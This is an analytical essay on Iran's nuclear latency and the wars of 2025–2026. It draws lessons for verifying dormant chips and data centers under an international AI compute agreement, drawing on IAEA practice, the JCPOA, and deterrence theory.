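Analysts quote breakout time anyway, because inspectors can measure uranium and centrifuges but can't easily measure progress in a design office. In 2007 breakout time was also a reasonable guide to when Iran could have a weapon. Enrichment was years from completion, and Treverton calls designing the weapon a well-understood engineering chore, so the uranium would probably have been ready last. By 2025 the uranium needed only days or weeks of further work, and weaponization had become the slowest task. A breakout time of one week was then a poor guide to when Iran could have a bomb, and the weaponization work could take place in ordinary workshops.

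### Enrichment to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. It was the only state without nuclear weapons to do so, according to an Agence France-Presse report in 24 Chasa.

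By June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, 184.1 kilograms to up to 20 percent and 6,024.4 kilograms to up to 5 percent, according to IAEA estimates that Reuters reported. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, these stocks would be enough for 10 weapons, one weapon and 12 weapons respectively. This assumes that none of the uranium-235 ends up in the waste. Allowing for the waste shown in the table, the 60 percent stock would be enough for nine weapons.

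### Two readings of one stockpile

On March 25, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the U.S. director of national intelligence, told the Senate that, in the intelligence agencies' view, Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003 (quoted in Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025)). She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. She also said that a long-standing taboo on discussing such weapons in public was eroding, which emboldened their advocates in Tehran (Iran International's *US sees Iran's advocates of nuclear arms emboldened* (2025)).

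Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a different assessment when he announced Israel's attack on June 13. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. Israel published little of the intelligence behind the weaponization claim. Trump sided with Netanyahu and said publicly that Gabbard was wrong.

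The United States and Israel hardly disagreed about Iran's uranium. The American agencies were watching for an order from Khamenei to build a weapon and had not seen one. Israel argued that by the time anyone saw the order, it might be too late to act. Both could have been right, since research that shortens the path to a weapon can begin before a leader decides to build one.

The IAEA's findings did not fully support either side. On June 12 its board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to a later IAEA report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak. In that finding, the board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began before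 they arrived, and they have never seen the plant (Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*).

Israel bombed Iran until June 24, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged much of Iran's enrichment equipment. Trump said they had "obliterated" the program, but a large part of the 60 percent uranium probably survived. The IAEA believes a little over 200 kilograms of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September, and canceled that agreement in November after the agency's board demanded a full account of its uranium.

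### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met three times early in 2026, with Oman mediating. Four Iranian officials told the New York Times what their side planned to offer, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages under inspection, then keep only a very low level of enrichment for medical research. The United States wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites, hand over the uranium and accept permanent limits.

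The last meeting was in Geneva on February 26. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, and the first strikes killed Khamenei, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. On March 4 Trump said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. IAEA head Rafael Grossi had said the day before that he had no evidence that Iran was building one. In her written testimony that month, Gabbard stated that Iran had not rebuilt its enrichment capability, but she left that passage out when she read the statement to the Senate (TIME, 2026). Asked about her 2025 testimony, she told the House that "context matters" and that she stood by the agencies' assessment, according to ABC News.

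Heavy fighting wound down in April, but the war has not ended. In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In October Grossi said he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites. In November he reported that the agency could not verify the 440.9 kilograms or conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. His report doesn't show that Iran has diverted anything.

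As of late November there was no deal. Iran's security chief said the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the two sides. Trump suggested he would give Iran until the new year to agree to peace (CBS News, *Iran War Updates*). On November 26 he said that if strikes resumed he would hit Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, though "we haven't seen any real activity there" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

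### How reliable the evidence of intent was

Weaponization work was the best evidence of intent because some of it had no other use, though much of it did. Iran developed exploding bridgewire detonators, which can set off several charges within a millionth of a second of each other, as one type of nuclear bomb requires. It told the IAEA that it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents, and listed five. Inspectors found that the dates didn't fit and that the accidents had nothing to do with the detonator program. Iran also said that its oil industry needed the detonators for cutting deep boreholes, and the agency accepted that the industry does use them that way. Overall, the evidence of weaponization was strong for the years before 2004 and weak for the years from 2004 to 2009. After that, outsiders had little evidence except Israel's unpublished claims.

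Undeclared sites were better evidence of concealment than of purpose. Iran's agreement with the IAEA in 2002 required it to disclose a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation. The purpose of the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain is even harder to judge, partly because a country that expects air strikes has reason to put almost anything valuable underground. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026), satellite images from 2026 show more road traffic there than ever before, but analysts can neither confirm nor rule out that Iran has installed centrifuges. Iran denies doing any nuclear work there and has not answered the IAEA's request for access.

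Civilian need was a useful test because Iran had so little of it. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) notes that the country's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Electricity therefore could not explain a stock at 60 percent. But a government might accumulate such a stock to bargain with as well as to build bombs. Steve Witkoff, an American negotiator, said that the Iranians had boasted in early 2026 of having 460 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for 11 bombs (Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of RFE/RL). If he is right, they were using the stock as leverage, which would be odd if they planned to rush to a bomb in secret. Witkoff was defending a decision to go to war, however, so his account calls for some caution.

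Obstruction was a fairly good sign that Iran was hiding something, but it also destroyed evidence of what Iran was hiding. In February 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex, where it suspected that Iran had installed a chamber for testing explosives. Satellite images then showed workers covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. In September 2015 Iranian technicians took samples there, under an arrangement that let the IAEA confirm their origin. The agency's director general visited the building and saw no chamber, and the samples did not support Iran's explanation that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives. Since June 2025 obstruction has been a much weaker sign. Iran says it will not readmit inspectors while the United States threatens to attack, and it would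 have reason to hide its uranium from bombers even if it had no plans for a weapon.

Leaders' public statements were the least reliable evidence. According to the IAEA's assessment, Iran's denial that it had ever run a coordinated weapons program was false. The American judgment of March 2025 depended on knowing whether Khamenei had privately changed his mind, not on public statements. His death made even good information about him a poor guide to what Iran will do next.

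### The opposite error in Iraq

Iran had a real capability, and analysts risked inferring from it a decision to build nuclear weapons. With Iraq, American analysts assumed such a decision and inferred a capability that did not exist. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA concluded were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy objected that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and matched the casings of a rocket that Iraq already made. The October 2002 intelligence estimate adopted the CIA's view, but investigators found after the 2003 invasion that the tubes were for rockets.

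A presidential commission later described the agencies as "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had wanted a nuclear weapon before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors since, so an ambiguous purchase looked like confirmation that he still wanted one. Bush wondered afterwards whether the agencies had underestimated the threat from Iran in 2007 because they were trying so hard not to repeat this mistake.

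### Hedging close to the threshold

One view is that Iran was attacked because of its latent capability. Once it had uranium enriched to 60 percent, it could quickly have enriched enough for a bomb, in a plant small enough to hide. A rival that waited for proof of a decision might have had no time to respond. On this view Iran's intentions hardly mattered, and its stock of uranium made it a target without giving it a weapon to deter an attack.

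The timing does not fit that view well. Iran held uranium enriched to 60 percent for four years before the strikes of June 2025. The United States attacked again in 2026 even though, according to its own intelligence agencies, Iran had not rebuilt its ability to enrich. Opportunity probably mattered too, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah in 2024.

The other view is that the United States created the danger by abandoning diplomacy. Under the JCPOA, Iran was about a year from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and it moved closer only after Washington withdrew. In February 2026, it reportedly offered to dilute the uranium stock that most worried its rivals. But some of the JCPOA's limits were due to expire from 2025, and Iran chose to enrich uranium to a level for which it had no evident civilian need. Witkoff also said Iran had refused an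 American proposal to stop enriching for ten years.

These views are compatible. The American withdrawal largely explains why Iran had the stock, and the stock helps explain why Iran's enemies thought an attack was worthwhile. The JCPOA years are fairly encouraging evidence about hedging. Iran kept a limited enrichment program under inspection, the other parties could calculate how much warning they would have, and the arrangement held until the United States left for reasons other than a breakout. The hedge then let Iran expand enrichment quickly, but the expansion did not restore the deal or protect Iran from attack.

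The attacks also left other states knowing less about Iran's nuclear work. IAEA inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily before June 2025, but since then Iran has kept them out of nearly every site except Bushehr. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that both rounds of military action followed IAEA findings. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. A government deciding whether to declare its stored chips under a compute agreement might worry that the declaration would give its rivals a list of targets.

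## Telling a hedge from ordinary investment, and limiting it by treaty

Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent looked suspicious partly because no power station in the country could use it. There is no equally clear sign in AI infrastructure, since all of it has commercial uses. A rival government would have to rely on weaker signs to judge whether a state was hedging, and a compute agreement would need rules that restrict hedgers without seriously hampering ordinary owners.

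### Five signs and their innocent explanations

The clearest sign of a hedge is a finished data center that stays empty for years. Keeping a one-gigawatt shell ready costs about $1.8 billion a year, so an owner that continues testing the pumps and paying for unused power seems to value the building for something other than revenue. But the owner may have lost its main tenant or be waiting for chips, and bad business decisions probably explain most of China's idle data centers in 2025. Some of these cases can be distinguished from a hedge because bankrupt owners tend to let equipment decay, but an owner that still expects customers will maintain a building as carefully as a defense ministry would.

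Who pays for a data center is more revealing than whether it has paying customers. A data center without any may belong to a technology company that builds for its own use, or to a university that does not charge its researchers. Cloud companies also keep many customers' names secret. But a ministry that pays rent on an empty hall and has no computing work of its own should be able to explain why.

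Hardened or military sites suggest that the owner expects an attack, but they can have other explanations. Armed forces need computers for payroll, logistics and intelligence, a disused base offers cheap land that is already fenced, and thick walls also protect against storms and saboteurs. *Article X* of the second version of MIRI's draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid "deliberate concealment measures" that impede other parties' monitoring from outside, such as by satellite. A state that put a data center's cooling towers under a false roof could therefore be in breach, whatever the building was for.

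Inspectors can check whether a site has more power than its declared work needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. A site that declares 10,000 but has a 100 MW grid connection could power roughly 90,000 more. The usual innocent explanation is that the owner plans to expand and applied for grid power early because the wait is long.

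The last sign of a hedge is a store of chips far from anyone who would use them, since operators normally keep spares near their servers. But one depot may serve several sites, distributors hold stock between sales, and chips can arrive before the building is ready, as Microsoft found. It is harder to explain why an owner would neither use nor sell new chips while they lose half their value.

### How far a sign should change an estimate

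Bayes' rule gives the probability that a state is hedging after a rival has seen a sign:

P(hedge | sign) = P(sign | hedge) × P(hedge) ÷ [P(sign | hedge) × P(hedge) + P(sign | no hedge) × P(no hedge)]

Nobody can measure these rates without an agreement in force, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a rival starts with a 10 percent estimate that a state is hedging. Idle shells appear in 80 percent of hedging states and 30 percent of others. A second sign, such as secret payments from a defense ministry to keep the shell empty, appears in 60 percent of hedging states and 5 percent of others. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 2,000 imaginary states:

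| | Hedging | Not hedging | Share that are hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| With an idle shell | 160 | 540 | 23% |
| With an idle shell and the second sign | 96 | 27 | 78% |

Finding an idle shell leaves the estimate well below 50 percent, because honest states so outnumber hedgers that most idle shells belong to them. The second sign raises the estimate more, even though fewer hedgers show it, because it is 12 times as common among hedgers as among others, while an idle shell is less than three times as common. If the rival looks for the second sign and doesn't find it, the estimate falls to about 11 percent, close to where it began.

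The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After the same two signs, a government that began at 1 percent would reach 24 percent, and one that began at 30 percent would reach 93 percent. Two allies could therefore study the same evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

The 78 percent figure also assumes that the signs are independent within each group, so that an idle shell makes the second sign no more likely among honest states or among hedgers. Suppose the second sign is a military site, and failed developers often sell their empty buildings to the army. Then 15 percent of the honest states with idle shells might show the second sign, rather than 5 percent. In that case 81 honest states would show both signs instead of 27, and the estimate would drop to 54 percent.

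In the extreme case, two intelligence agencies report the same empty building from the same satellite photograph. The second report adds no evidence, so the estimate should stay at 23 percent, but an analyst who treated the reports as independent would raise it to 44 percent. Dependence can also strengthen a case. If the ordinary reasons for an idle shell made the second sign rarer, so that only 2 percent of honest states with idle shells showed it, the estimate would rise to 90 percent. Analysts therefore have to ask whether one innocent cause could produce both signs.

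A hedging state that knew the list would try not to match it. Renting out a tenth of the building might be enough to make it look like a business with few customers. If idle shells became no more common among hedgers than among other states, finding one would not help inspectors identify a hedger.

### What verification methods can detect

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes much the same case as MIRI for monitoring computation rather than data or algorithms. But most of the proposed methods were designed for running chips.

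Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each meant to work largely without the others. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chips keep records of what the chips do.
- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, which inspectors compare with the work the operator has declared.

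The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, but whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology.

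Chips in boxes produce no records or network traffic. A power meter could confirm that a hall was switched off but could not show what its owner planned to do with it. The human layers of verification are therefore the most useful against hedging, because an engineer or an accountant may know why a building is empty. Baker and colleagues warn that the effectiveness of these layers is uncertain. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and very few people might need to know that an empty building is a hedge.

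Other proposals also include checks that work only on running chips. MIRI suggests keeping logs of chip activity, repeating some of the work on trusted machines, and classifying work by its power use. Scher and Thiergart consider having chips prove where they are by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world, which a chip without power cannot do. Their simpler method would also work on a warehouse of unpowered chips. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could begin this immediately if they gave inspectors access.

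*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special verification hardware in data centers and build a facility that both sides trusted to check confidential work. The study makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training among small sites with little loss. It finds that a state acting alone, with satellites and spies, can learn the broad outlines of another's investment in computing and power but not reliably what the computers are doing. Outsiders can therefore probably find a large dormant shell without anyone's permission, but they would still be unsure of its purpose.

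Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examined how small a running facility can be before outsiders lose sight of it:

| Running facility | Steady power use | Cooling visible from outside | Ordinary sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | In power use: smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
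| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This threshold is uncertain because it rests on one open-source analysis, in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state conceals its sites, for example by generating power off the grid, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

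Koopmanschap and Barten also use data from Epoch AI to report how many chips outsiders can trace. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The rest were about 1.1 million in China and 3.4 million elsewhere, with a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered sites with only 15 percent of the chips, though Epoch AI did not look for small data centers.

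None of these size limits applies to a reserve stock. Boxed chips need no cooling and almost no power, so a warehouse of 100,000 would look like any other warehouse. An empty shell is easier to find because its cooling towers are visible, but cold towers do not show whether the hall contains chips. When the agreement began, states would have to find stored chips through sales records, informants and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states would have to search only once if they then tracked all new production.

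### The centrifuges in Hall B

An agreement can let a state keep surplus equipment but restrict its use, as the JCPOA did with Iran's centrifuges. Iran had nearly 20,000 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges and agreed to keep about 6,100 installed, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Iran did not have to destroy the machines it removed, which numbered more than 13,000 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

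*Annex I*, the deal's list of nuclear commitments published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to move its surplus centrifuges to Hall B of its enrichment plant at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring for 15 years. About 2,000 of them came from the underground plant at Fordow, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran also had to remove and store the centrifuges' pipes and valves, and the frequency inverters that control their power supply. At Fordow it removed the electrical cabling as well and, in one wing, the blocks on which the centrifuges had stood. To reverse the cut, Iran would have had to rebuild the halls and return the centrifuges.

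Iran could take a centrifuge out of storage only to replace a failed or damaged one of the same type, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the fault. It could not make new IR-1s until the stock fell to 500, and then only enough to keep the stock at that level. Electronic seals would transmit their status to inspectors, who could visit the relevant buildings daily.

The annex also set different degrees of dormancy for other machines. Four groups of centrifuges at Fordow, nearly 700 in all, were to end up installed but not spinning. At the pilot plant in Natanz, one group stayed in place with its rotors (the parts that spin) removed and resin in its pipes. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make a limited number of advanced centrifuges, at first without rotors. So negotiators could choose roughly how much work it would take to bring each set of machines into use.

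The 13,000 centrifuges stored in Hall B could have done about 11,700 separative work units a year, assuming 0.9 each. That is more than two and a half times the capacity of the 5,060 still enriching uranium. If Iran could have reinstalled them instantly, its breakout time from the permitted stock of uranium would have dropped from just under 12 months to a little over three. The one-year standard therefore depended on reinstallation being slow and on inspectors seeing it begin.

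The surplus was also far more than Iran needed for repairs. If 10 percent of the installed machines had failed each year, the store would have taken about 20 years to fall to 500, twice as long as the limit of 5,060 was due to apply. In effect, the deal let Iran keep a hedge as long as others could monitor it. Iran probably found this easier to accept than destroying equipment it had spent years building, though nobody knows whether it would have refused a stricter deal.

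Seals can reveal that a state is removing equipment but cannot stop it, and Iran began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left. Under the deal's main text, in a copy from the nonproliferation group NTI, its terms should not be considered "as setting precedents for any other state", but negotiators could still borrow the method. A more serious problem is that a company that sealed its chips would give up income, whereas surplus centrifuges had almost no other use.

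### Rules for dormant AI assets

The mildest rule would require states to declare their dormant assets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties report each year how much of certain dual-use chemicals they made, processed, consumed, imported and exported (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). National totals reveal little about any one company. But inspectors could not check a total for data centers without a list of sites. A register of every powered building above 10 MW would close a gap in MIRI's draft, which registers chips but not buildings.

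Companies would dislike disclosure, judging by how few Texas projects agreed to publish their answers to the grid operator. Confidential filing would protect them from competitors, but governments might still fear giving a rival state a list of targets.

A declaration rule would also make the evidence easier to interpret. Honest owners would register their shells, so an unregistered one would be a strong sign of hedging. If rivals found unregistered shells in 40 percent of hedging states and only 2 percent of others, finding one would by itself raise the estimate in the earlier example from 10 percent to 69 percent, compared with 23 percent for an idle shell without the rule.

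A test of civilian need would go further by requiring owners to justify what they hold. The JCPOA allowed Iran 500 spare centrifuges, about 8 percent of the number it kept installed. The same proportion of a 100,000-H100 fleet would be 8,000 spare chips. Those spares alone could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under four days, but would need more than four years for the 4 × 10^26 FLOP run in the breakout example. An allowance for repairs is therefore safe only if the training that rivals fear is much larger than the cap.

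Owners would give up the most secrecy if the test applied to buildings, because inspectors would have to read their contracts and sales forecasts. If owners judged their own need instead, the rule might achieve as little as Japan's promise to hold no surplus plutonium. If the agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies could also argue on legal grounds against a strict test, because that treaty's controls must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of its members, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

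Sealed storage under inspection reveals much less, because new chips in boxes contain no models, code or customer data. Inspectors would record serial numbers, test a sample to make sure the boxes held working chips, and seal the store. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place worldwide. But the commercial cost is high, because sealed chips earn nothing while they go out of date. Owners would probably volunteer only chips they could not use, unless governments paid them.

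An empty building would be cheaper to seal, since only the building's own equipment would go out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. A seal and a meter there would let inspectors confirm that a hall was still off without entering it often. To make reactivation slower, the parties could store the pumps or network cables elsewhere, as was done with Iran's pipework. All this is technically easier than checking what a busy data center is doing, which Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet do. Military sites would still be difficult. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but they admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

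A ceiling on dormant capacity would limit the size of the hedge directly, and inspectors would need to know only how much power each site had and whether it was in use. The difficulty is that a growing industry always has unfinished or newly finished buildings. If demand multiplies by g each year and companies build t years ahead, then

empty capacity ÷ capacity in use = g^t − 1

With growth of 20 percent a year, building six months ahead leaves about 10 percent of capacity empty. That share rises to 41 percent if demand doubles every year, and would be 57 percent at the 146 percent growth that China reported for the year to September 2026. A 10 percent ceiling on empty capacity would therefore suit an agreement that had already slowed chip production, but today it would force companies to delay ordinary construction. Governments would also have to divide the national allowance among competing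 firms.

Requiring notice before activation would probably disrupt commerce least. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice before chips move but none before a state brings an empty building into use. If owners had to give 90 days' notice before installing chips, a developer could file during construction, or when it ordered the chips, and lose no time. But competitors might learn its opening date, and a sudden change of plan would be expensive, since a one-gigawatt site can earn about $2 billion a month.

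A government that had decided to break out would not give honest notice, but installing chips without notice would be a violation before any training began. In the breakout example, rivals of a state with all three assets would then have grounds to act with seven months left instead of four.

The state could still give notice and claim the chips were for a new commercial service. Inspectors could respond by allowing activation only if the chips were connected in an approved way. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything outside. Such a group could answer customers' questions but could not join a large training run efficiently. They think engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. A state that wanted to train would first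 have to replace the cables in a building inspectors were already watching.

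## Whether an unbuilt weapon can deter: virtual arsenals and the evidence

Some nuclear thinkers have argued that if every party to a disarmament agreement could quickly rebuild the weapons it had given up, no party would gain much by cheating. They call this weaponless deterrence, in which the known ability to rebuild weapons, rather than weapons in hand, deters an attack or a violation. A government could use the same argument to defend keeping stored chips and empty data centers under a compute agreement. Limits on these dormant assets make sense if the ability to rebuild is instead mainly a danger.

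No nuclear power has tried weaponless deterrence, so the evidence comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Political scientists disagree about what it shows.

### Schell's case for abolition

The American writer Jonathan Schell set out the argument in *The Abolition* (1984). It has four steps:

1. People cannot unlearn how to build nuclear weapons. If states dismantled every warhead, the knowledge and the industry would remain.
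2. The only acceptable purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter other states from using theirs.
3. Retaliation deters because the attacker expects to suffer it, and it need not come within the hour. An attacker whose victim will rebuild and strike back in a few weeks still has nothing to gain.
4. States could therefore dismantle their weapons and rely on their ability to rebuild them.

In October 1984, a reader named John Clarke restated Schell's argument in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that Schell hoped experts would find a rearmament time of about a month short enough to deter. Having no built warheads to launch would protect against accidents and momentary passions. Schell also proposed defenses against nuclear attack, so that a cheater with a few hidden bombs couldn't be sure of delivering them.

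Critics complained that this wasn't really abolition. McFarlane (1984) objected in *The Abolition*, a review of the book, that the plan continued the policy of deterrence. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, conceded in his reply to Clarke that he had no answer to the argument itself. But he thought that no nuclear power was willing to disarm, and that none could rearm within about a month of getting rid of everything.

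Schell's third step is the weakest because it assumes that the victim can still rebuild after the attack. A missile submarine at sea will probably survive a surprise attack on its country, but a bomb factory may not.

Schell kept to the main idea for decades. In *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that states can never entirely erase their latent nuclear capacity. He also concluded that if a great power such as Russia broke an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. The ability to rebuild would then be the only means of enforcing the agreement.

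### Mazarr's virtual arsenals

The political scientist Michael Mazarr turned the idea into a proposal for military planners. In *Virtual nuclear arsenals*, Mazarr (1995) uses "virtual arsenal" to mean a posture in which states keep no assembled weapons but can still rebuild them. In 1997 he edited a book about it that includes Waltz's *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*.

The nuclear powers would ban assembled, ready-to-use weapons. They would take warheads off missiles and bombers and, in stricter versions, dismantle the warheads too. They would keep the components, including the plutonium cores, along with the missiles, the laboratories and the people who know how to reassemble the weapons. Inspectors would watch the storage sites and the missiles so that other states would learn quickly if anyone began reassembly.

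Negotiators could set the rebuilding time by choosing how weapons are stored. A warhead stored near its missile might be ready in days, while one whose core was stored far away might take weeks or months. The Iran deal later did something similar with centrifuges. The American warhead reserve is a weaker precedent because it has always supplemented a large force of deployed weapons, whereas Mazarr's scheme would leave only the reserve.

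### The race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, gave the best-known objection in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He doubted that "having the bomb" was a yes-or-no matter. He remarked that Switzerland didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow. He thought the useful answer was a schedule showing how many weapons a government could produce by which date. A disarmed world would still have such schedules, and every government would study its rivals'.

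If a major war then seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, so it would start rebuilding its own. Schelling suggested that the first to finish could bomb its enemy's rebuilding sites, continue to rearm and demand surrender. It could also threaten an attack unless the enemy admitted teams to find and dismantle those sites, or try to kill the enemy's leaders. A government could describe any of these as self-defense. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," Schelling wrote. He expected the former nuclear powers to keep rearmament plans ready for immediate use, with lists of targets and regular drills.

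He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and that they were invented, built and used before the war ended. He also doubted that inspectors could find every hidden stock, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator.

Schelling's worry about storing warheads away from missiles applies to Mazarr's plan. An enemy can disable an assembled missile only by destroying it, but if the warhead is stored elsewhere, the enemy can also destroy the warhead or the road between them. Inspections make this worse because they reveal where the warheads are.

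Charles Glaser's *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008), which Schelling cites as an exception to the general neglect of the problem, belongs to a related line of argument. The closer states come to zero warheads, the more a small violation or a short head start is worth. A state gains little by hiding 10 warheads when it and its rival have 1,000 each, but the same 10 give it a monopoly when both are supposed to have none.

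Bollfrass (2009) replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling exaggerated what a few bombs can do. Bollfrass argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that wars end when armies lose. He expected the major powers to disarm only after they had accepted this, improved their relations and agreed to punish any violator swiftly with conventional forces. They would have plans to rearm, but would weigh the consequences before acting on them. The military part of this reply is open to dispute, since Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki and historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed. The political part largely assumes that relations stay good, whereas Schelling asked what would happen once they broke down.

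### When going first gains nothing

A stronger reply to Schelling is that even if states might race to rebuild, winning the race could be made worthless. If each state's rebuilding capacity is dispersed, well protected and about equal to its rival's, the state that finishes first can't destroy enough of the other's capacity to escape retaliation. Schelling himself credited dispersal with making American missiles safer during the Cold War, when the air force spaced out its silos so that one enemy weapon couldn't destroy two of them.

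A hypothetical example shows why all three conditions matter. Two disarmed states, A and B, each have 20 rebuilding sites, and each site can produce one bomb in 30 days. A starts five days before B. On day 30, A has 20 bombs and B has none. For the next five days, A can attack without immediate nuclear retaliation. The table shows what would be left of B's sites after an attack, assuming that A knows where they all are and that each bomb succeeds or fails independently. The last two rows change the number of A's bombs or B's sites.

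| B's sites | A's bombs | Chance that a bomb destroys its target | Sites B can expect to keep | Chance that B keeps none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, well protected | 20 | 60% | 8 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 20, poorly protected | 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20, well protected | 60 | 60% | 1.3 | 27% |
| 2, well protected | 20 | 60% | Almost none | Over 99.9% |

In the first row, A would use all its bombs and then, five days later, face an enemy with about eight. A cautious government wouldn't attack then. In the other rows, poor protection, unequal capacity or a lack of dispersal makes an attack much more tempting.

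B could do still better by hiding some sites, but then inspectors couldn't count them, and A might suspect that B had many more than 20. A virtual arsenal has to rely more on thick concrete and a large number of sites than on secrecy, and would therefore be expensive. Schelling also suggested, without much confidence, that the two sides might agree in a crisis to rearm together, each building a small deterrent while the inspectors who had monitored disarmament stayed to watch.

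### How latent deterrence could work for unarmed states

States that never had nuclear weapons have used the threat of building them. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that an armed attack on his country would lead it to acquire nuclear weapons. He added that whether it would have to start making bombs "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". The threat had some basis, because Yugoslavia had built a small plutonium-separation facility near Belgrade by 1966.

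*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of a 2024 book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, opens with this threat and names three ways in which one like it might work:

- Proliferation: an attack would push the victim to build nuclear weapons, so even a successful attacker would end up with a nuclear-armed enemy.
- Delayed attack: the victim might finish a bomb during the war and use it. This can work only if the victim holds out long enough.
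- Doubt: the attacker can't be sure that the victim doesn't already have a bomb.

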